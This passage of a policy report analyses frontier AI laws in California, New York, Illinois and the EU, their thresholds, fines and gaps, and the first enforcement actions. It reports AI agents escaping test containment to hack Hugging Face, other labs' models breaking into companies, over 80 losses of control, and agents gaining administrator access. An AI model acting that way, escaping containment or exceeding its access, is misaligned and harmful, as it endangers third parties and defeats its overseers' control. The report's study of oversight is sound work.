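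The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is harder to interpret. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, so it was running late almost as soon as the rule took effect. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed the safeguards against distillation, and said that the computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. Because Z.ai is losing access to both distillation and computing power at once, it will be difficult to tell later which loss mattered more.

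Able Chinese teams stayed within months of the frontier despite the US chip export controls, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that skill matters more than chips. For most of the period, the controls reduced Chinese companies' compute much less than they appeared to, because the companies could use stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips. They could also copy the outputs and methods of the leader they were following.

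Skill still matters. If Moonshot's new architecture is 2.5 times as efficient, it gained the company about four months on IFP's scale, although some of that gain only keeps up with rivals' improvements. The claim that scarcity itself produces better methods is less convincing. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find efficiency gains faster than rich ones, which can run more experiments.

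The evidence fits both readings reasonably well if the controls delayed Chinese laboratories by some months and skill and copying made up much of that delay. The next year should be a better test than the previous four, because the government is finally restricting most of the compute while American companies restrict distillation.

### What carries over to a domestic laboratory

A government could take compute away from a domestic company more easily than from a foreign one. The export controls leaked mainly through foreign data centers, smugglers and foreign chipmakers. At home, regulators could inspect the few American companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two laboratories could try to train abroad, but a domestic rule could apply according to where a company is headquartered, as the November rule does.

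A leading laboratory also has nobody ahead of it to copy. If a law restricted only one American company, that company could distill its rivals' models and recover some of the lost time, much as Moonshot did. Distillation would mostly stop being an option if the law restricted all American companies. Such a law would also slow Chinese laboratories somewhat, because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that limits on American laboratories would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

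On IFP's scale, halving a laboratory's compute sets it back only about three months, and taking away 90% sets it back about 11. After that, the laboratory advances at its previous pace, provided its compute keeps growing as fast as before. A rule that also stopped this growth would put it further behind every year. The scale is crude and based on past trends, so it may not hold while AI is speeding up research, but it suggests that a law would have to limit growth in compute to do more than postpone a model.

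Political persistence may be the hardest part of the export controls to reproduce domestically. The government took three years to close the rental gap, never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and reversed itself on the H20, even though the companies it meant to slow were foreign and politically unpopular. A domestic limit would fall on companies with American employees, investors and customers, who would presumably resist it harder.

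The export controls also affect only the speed of development. They may delay Kimi K4 by half a year, but they don't require Moonshot to test the model before releasing its weights, and they don't make the team better at finding flaws in it.

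## The laws as written: who is covered and what a violation costs

Current US and European laws mostly require frontier developers to publish documents and report incidents. None lets an authority halt a training run, and a cap on a domestic laboratory's compute is still hypothetical.

Four laws matter most. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

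| Law | Trigger | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Grade of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation | Disclosure, and precautions that the developer chooses |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as California |
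| Illinois | Same as California | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency receives reports | Same as New York | Same as California, with a yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market; stricter duties usually start at 10^25 FLOP | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disclosure and compulsory precautions |

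### What developers have to do

The three state laws share most of their wording. The California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses precautions, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. California doesn't prescribe the precautions, but it can fine a company that breaks its own framework. This makes voluntary promises binding, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

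A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident is narrow, and covers the theft of a model only if it results in death or injury. A developer would therefore probably have nothing to report if a foreign government secretly copied its best model.

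New York's version is a little tougher. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires the framework to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. The new office can add reporting requirements without new legislation, and it charges large developers for its running costs. But the act has no whistleblower protections, whereas California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage risk.

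Illinois added an audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the United States. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including its own framework. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see documents that the public sees only in redacted form. Checking a laboratory's safety takes some of the same scarce skill as running a safe one, and Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors because financial auditors don't know much about AI safety and AI safety researchers have rarely conducted formal audits.

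The EU requires more. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties apply regardless of what the provider has promised. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models on other grounds, such as how many people use them.

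### Why none of them can halt training

The wording of the New York and Illinois laws comes closest to requiring a license. In both states, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and neither state lets officials reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

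The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A developer that trained a model illegally for a year would owe $365,000, about what Anthropic has recently spent on compute every five minutes. It would also owe its unpaid share of the office's costs.

The EU has a much stronger power, though it concerns sales. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can even require a provider to take a model off the market. A company that lost its European customers would have less money for the next training run, but it could keep training and sell the model elsewhere.

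As written, all four laws require disclosure. The EU also requires precautions, and the states do so in a weaker form. A safety test may delay a release by a few weeks, but legislatures did not write these laws to slow development.

### Developers and models that the triggers miss

Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, assuming H100s that cost $2 an hour each and run at 35% of their peak speed, so a company like that could pay for several runs before it earned anything.

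Such a company would count as a frontier developer but not as a large one. It would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. When it released a model, it would only have to provide a short report on matters such as the release date and supported languages. The main fines in all three states apply only to large developers, so violating even these lighter duties carries no civil penalty. California legislators recognized part of this problem in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

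The compute threshold also misses capable models from rich companies. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 3 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and the more capable GPT-5 with less. OpenAI may well be a frontier developer because of other models, but the framework and the release report cover only models above the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is below both the American and EU thresholds.

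The counting rules widen the gap. Under the state laws, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. The laws don't mention failed experiments or the compute used to train a different model whose outputs the developer then distilled. A laboratory could therefore use far more than 10^26 FLOP in total and still produce a strong model that no state law covers.

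Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes that keep them aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier. Only the legislature can adopt those changes, and algorithmic progress could make the definitions outdated if it delays by even one session.

Models that a company uses only internally are a separate gap, which the American laws handle better than the European one. The state thresholds depend on training, not release. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the company can choose the alternative schedule, while in New York the office has to agree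 to it. The summaries are confidential, so the public learns about a model's risk assessments only if the developer releases the model to outsiders.

In the EU, most duties begin when a provider "places a model on the market". That means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. A company in San Francisco does this by letting customers in Paris use its model, or by selling its own product there with the model built in.

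The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market, and a company that keeps a model for its own researchers generally hasn't placed it on the market. Under its preamble, the Act could cover some internal uses, such as those essential to a product the company sells to others, but it is doubtful that this includes a model that only speeds up AI research. Anthropic's recent acceleration showed up mainly in its unreleased models, so the Act may not apply to the models that matter most for the pace of development.

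### When a fine changes a company's decision

Economists usually analyze deterrence by asking what a company would do if it cared only about money. It complies when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it gets caught and has to pay, F is the fine and G is what it gains from the violation. Suppose that p is 0.5, which is generous for a regulator with few staff, and that breaking the law lets the company release a model a month early and gain one month's revenue.

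The smallest company subject to all the duties in the state laws has just over $500 million in annual revenue. The second row below shows a company with an illustrative revenue of $60 billion.

| Annual revenue | Gain from violating | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a fine of 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $42 million | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $60 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 million | $900 million |

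Neither fine is large enough to deter either company. The flat fine is too small by a factor of about 83 for the smaller company and 10,000 for the larger one, so it has the least effect on the companies with the most compute. The EU's fine grows with the company and is too small by a factor of 5.6 for both. Even if every violation were detected, the EU's fine wouldn't be enough, because 3% of a year's turnover is only 11 days of revenue.

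The gain is probably less than a month's revenue, since customers keep paying for the old model while they wait and the new one costs money to run. If it is less than 18% of a month's revenue, the EU's fine is large enough to deter a violation. A $1 million fine deters only violations that gain the company less than $500,000. That may well be enough to make a company publish a framework or file a report, which costs little, but it is much too small to make a company postpone a valuable release because its own framework requires more tests.

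Repeated violations would raise the total. For the $500 million company, California would need to prove 84 violations at $1 million each before the expected fines exceeded a month's revenue. New York would need 29, because later violations cost up to $3 million. The statutes don't specify whether a month of unlawful use counts as one violation or thirty, so the courts may have to decide. The Illinois audit raises the expected fines by increasing the chance of getting caught.

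Losing the market is a much bigger threat than the fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more. The same formula supports his second point. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of a developer's revenue and the AI Office removes its models for a year. The company loses 73 days of total revenue, plus the 11-day fine. Half of that is 42 days, more than the month it stood to gain. The ban would have to last at least eight months to outweigh that gain, and a company that expected regulators to back down sooner might take the chance.

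An injunction, a court order to stop, prevents a company from paying the fine and carrying on. But at a 50% chance of detection, it still isn't enough to make a month-long violation unprofitable. Even if a judge acted on the first day, the company would keep the month's revenue half the time. Its expected gain would be about 15 days' revenue, while the expected EU-sized fine would be 5.5 days' revenue. An injunction deters more if it lasts longer than the violation would have. None of the state laws expressly lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a model. California's law allows injunctions to protect whistleblowers, and Wilson Sonsini notes that those employees can sue the company themselves.

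None of the four laws includes personal penalties for executives. A company's shareholders pay its fines, while the executives who chose to release early may collect bonuses and see their shares rise. The company's revenue couldn't compensate those executives for prison or a ban from running a company, and even a small chance of conviction might deter them.

### How the bills got weaker

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have gone much further by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models completely and to hire outside auditors. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a "kill switch" and third-party audits among the ideas left out of SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could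 give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of a compute threshold, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made assessments of internal use confidential. The smaller fine matters less than it seems, because an expected cost of $5 million wouldn't have outweighed a month's revenue either. The other changes reduced the information available to the public, which was the law's main benefit. Anthropic supported the bill, so developers didn't all take the same position.

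New York Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise adopted much of the Californian wording, lowered the fines and left out audits and whistleblower protections, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Hochul's stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The texts don't show how much of this was lobbying and how much was a sincere view about drafting. Illinois then passed an audit requirement, so the weakening wasn't inevitable.

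The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, supports light federal regulation. Public First, with money from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others, favors stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms and Public First spent more than $63 million.

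The political spending had mixed results. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. Legislators elsewhere may have taken his loss as a warning. But the spending against him also angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the two sides had put only 5% of their direct spending into competitive general-election races, apparently because AI had become so unpopular. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress.

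### Attempts to override state law

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. One such law could remove developers' duties in California, New York and Illinois at once. Legislators quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimate that these three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so leaving them isn't a realistic way for developers to avoid those duties.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed that December, Axios reported in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

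President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. No court had settled the question by the end of November.

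The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. The original text would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, as the best federal safety framework yet, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption of state law would make it do more harm than good.

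Technology companies argue that they need one national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost all from extra tax revenue. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, says that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak argument against the three frontier laws, because their thresholds are practically identical and most of their duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, though it may be true of state AI laws in general.

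Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that after the midterms Democrats will control both houses from January, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would make federal law a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte still hopes that an AI bill from the summer will pass the House before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). As of early December, no federal statute has displaced any of the three state laws.

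### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters don't claim these laws would stop a reckless developer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. Yudkowsky feared in 2001 that legislators would impose measures that merely sound plausible, and requiring companies to publish their own methods also makes that less likely.

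Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes deciding when to regulate as a dilemma about evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose how well they work. Officials check those claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, provided that the evidence arrives and somebody can act on it, but both conditions are doubtful. The state laws leave out thefts that injure nobody, and the fines are too small to make a company reveal something that would cost it a month of sales. California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and New York's follows in 2028. The summaries will combine incidents from different companies and leave out their names, so readers won't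 be able to tell which company is worst at safety.

Pre-emption would threaten the second condition. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objects to a proposal to block state rules for three years and calls that period "a lifetime in AI". If algorithms improve at the pace Epoch AI thinks most likely, a developer could match a model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold with a thousandth of the compute by the end of those three years.

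Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Such a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and the president could veto it even if it passed.

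## The first enforcement against frontier developers

Enforcement against frontier developers began in the second half of 2026, after AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into another company. California sued OpenAI, and the European Commission used its new powers under the AI Act to demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Neither has yet won a fine or a court order.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

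In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in a supposedly isolated environment. Agents (models carrying out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

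The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in the state's lawsuit. OpenAI has said it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Other laboratories had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (TVN24, *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*). Google made a similar announcement on 18 September about a Gemini model and three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

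Within about two months, three of the five largest developers each disclosed a failure to contain their own models. All three have plenty of money, chips and skill at building models, so their failures are fairly good evidence that none of these guarantees skill at making models safe. The disclosures are much less useful for ranking the three teams, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

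### From investigation to lawsuit

State officials first asked OpenAI for information. In August, a group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in early September. He already had some leverage over the company through a binding agreement it signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. As part of the investigation, Bonta served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, apparently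 on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena.

He sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena and about four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That is quick for a government lawsuit against a large company. The 31-page complaint makes two claims.

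One claim is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarizes the state's argument that the danger unsafe testing poses to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs its benefits to society.

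No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state attributes that number to OpenAI itself, but IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT. At least eight states allege that the chatbot harmed children and gave dangerous medical advice, among other things, according to the Associated Press. British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Those cases concern a finished product's alleged harm to its users or people around them. Bonta's case is more relevant here because it challenges how a laboratory develops and tests models before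 anyone can buy them.

### Why California used older laws

Bonta didn't bring either claim under SB 53, which would not have suited them well. The law generally treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody is hurt or killed, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also doesn't expressly provide for the kind of court order Bonta wants.

SB 53 could still matter to the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a violation of another statute can support a claim. OpenAI's alleged breach of its own policies resembles a violation of SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their published frameworks, but the state would have to show that those policies were part of OpenAI's framework.

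The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has accused OpenAI more directly, alleging that its September 2026 releases breached SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law, and Bonta's suit centers on testing and public assurances. If he took up the complaint and won, a $1 million fine would mean little to OpenAI. A ruling on how strictly a developer must follow its framework would matter more, because it would apply to every large developer in the state.

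One weakness of the older laws is that part of the state's case depends on OpenAI's public promises. A laboratory that had promised less would have been less exposed to a claim of deception. The public nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the danger, not the company's promises, but it is less predictable because the judge has to weigh the harm from testing against its value.

On the other hand, general laws are harder for the industry to weaken. Lobbyists can ask a legislature to cut the fines in an AI bill, but the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business in California. Depending on its wording, a federal law that displaced SB 53 might still allow this suit to proceed.

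### What California wants

Engadget reports that the state wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The $2,500 penalty per violation is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a business misled. The last row below assumes a million customers for illustration, and the number of agents comes from IBTimes UK's account of the complaint.

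| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each misled customer | 1 million | $5 billion |

Only the last total would be likely to affect OpenAI's decisions, and a judge would have many reasons to choose a lower one.

The penalty of surrendering profits grows with the gain, but a company that loses only what it gained, and only when it gets caught, still comes out ahead on average. Profits are also hard to identify when the conduct at issue is testing a model the company hasn't sold.

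A court order would therefore probably matter more than the money. In terms of the four grades of constraint, it would make OpenAI take precautions, and it might also slow the company a little if some experiments had to wait for the new environments. None of the reported remedies would stop OpenAI from training models.

### The dispute over information

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The complaint alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Associated Press quotes Bonta as saying the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

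OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

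Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI could have published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack while refusing to hand over details of dozens of smaller incidents. If the allegation is true, it is a serious problem for disclosure laws, because even an attorney general with a subpoena and a well-publicized case couldn't get a full list of incidents. It would also suggest that OpenAI thinks revealing the list would harm it.

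Pusateri's complaint about unequal treatment is factually reasonable, given what Anthropic and Google disclosed. It is a weak legal defense, but it raises a policy problem, because an order against one laboratory burdens that laboratory and leaves its rivals free to test as before. If the order only requires better containment, the slowdown is probably too small for this to matter much. It would matter if a judge ordered OpenAI alone to stop testing for several months.

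### Brussels asks questions

The European Commission was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic before it could enforce the AI Act. Foo reported the talks on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. TVN24 quotes an EU official as saying that both companies had told Brussels about the incidents before announcing them.

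The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already discussed the requests on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later date probably comes from her LinkedIn post that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions.

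More than 30 companies received requests. Virkkunen later said about 10 developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 companies got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She didn't name recipients in August, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

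OpenAI and Anthropic may have received their letters after the first batch went out. In August Virkkunen said that the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Constantin (2026) relays a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office wrote to the two companies after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

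The safety questions cover how developers secure their models against theft and escape, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models already in use. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission also sent guidelines for outside evaluations.

According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and after that it risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can use its stronger powers over the model itself. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, called the requests a necessary first step but said they can't enforce the Act on their own.

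The AI Office may struggle to take the later steps. It has about 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, while Anthropic has more than 40 times as many. The same report says that American export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again. So a foreign government can delay the regulator even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

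### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The European Commission told Soares that providers' duties under the AI Act apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, made a narrower claim to The New Indian Express, saying that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

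Several legal experts doubt this. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Lawyers in Constantin's account go further and argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the law, also say that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. They want the liability rules that the EU shelved.

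The Commission's position is easier to defend for models sold in Europe, because regulators can plausibly ask whether the company managed the risks throughout a model's development. GPT-5.6, one of the two models in the Hugging Face test, could be such a model. The other was unreleased, and the research exemption is a much better fit for a model that a company never sells.

Even if the Commission is right about the law, its strongest remedy, withdrawing a product from the market, doesn't suit a model that isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and switched to another. He suggests requiring measures that apply to future tests, such as restricting internet access until a company has fixed the problem. He would also check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the commitments they made when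 they signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

The Commission has taken a broad view of the reporting rules in at least one earlier case. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. The Commission could not fine anyone for this at the time.

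### What the companies changed

So far, enforcement has most clearly affected disclosure. The public learned from California's complaint that OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control, a number the company might never have published otherwise. In Europe, Regnier claims the rules have already forced companies to give regulators information, but he declined to say what.

OpenAI's reporting to the Commission may have improved too. It didn't file the required report in May, but in July it told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before telling the public. The Act's approaching enforcement date could explain the difference. So could the size of the attack, and the possibility that Hugging Face, which already knew about it, would tell the Commission itself.

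OpenAI has also taken more precautions. It promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). By the time of the subpoena, Pusateri was saying the company had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified affected organizations and published its findings. The lawsuit can't have caused changes that came before it, though the prospect of being sued might have.

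OpenAI would probably have done most of this anyway. The attack embarrassed it in front of its customers, and the complaint alleges that the company's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. A company whose agents can take over its infrastructure has a strong reason to contain them, whatever the law requires. An outside authority could make a difference when tight containment would delay a valuable experiment, because the company then has less reason to maintain it.

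There is no sign that enforcement slowed development. OpenAI released new models in September, while California was investigating it. METR still found faster progress at Anthropic in October, after the EU had sent its first requests. OpenAI paused some training during this period, but no authority required it to. The authorities hadn't tried to slow any developer either, and asking a company how it secures its models is a poor test of whether a regulator could make it stop training them.

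### What four months can't settle

The public record covers one lawsuit with no ruling and one round of requests whose answers are secret. It gives people little reason to change their views on whether these laws work, because both sides would have predicted the same events. People who expect the AI Act to force laboratories to contain their models and people who expect it to achieve nothing would both have predicted polite questions in its first four months. California's suit would also have started with a complaint and a denial whether or not the law was effective.

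The law's effect is also hard to separate from everything else that happened after July. The break-in led to the investigations, but also to bad publicity, pressure from other companies and OpenAI's own repairs. No comparable laboratory had the same accident in a place without regulators, so there is no case to compare with OpenAI's.

The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Hugging Face noticed the attack and contacted OpenAI, so the incident would have been hard to hide. Outsiders see nothing when a company cancels a dangerous test because of a law, or when it runs the test and hides the result. Counting lawsuits would therefore miss both these successes of the law and these failures.

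Cases where a developer has more to lose by complying could be more informative. A California judge could order OpenAI to hand over its full list of incidents, or to stop certain tests until it can contain them. The AI Office could demand changes to a model that its developer has no plans to sell. OpenAI has so far faced few demands that conflict with its own interest in fixing its security, so there is little evidence of whether it would obey one.

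## Rich developers and the law in other industries

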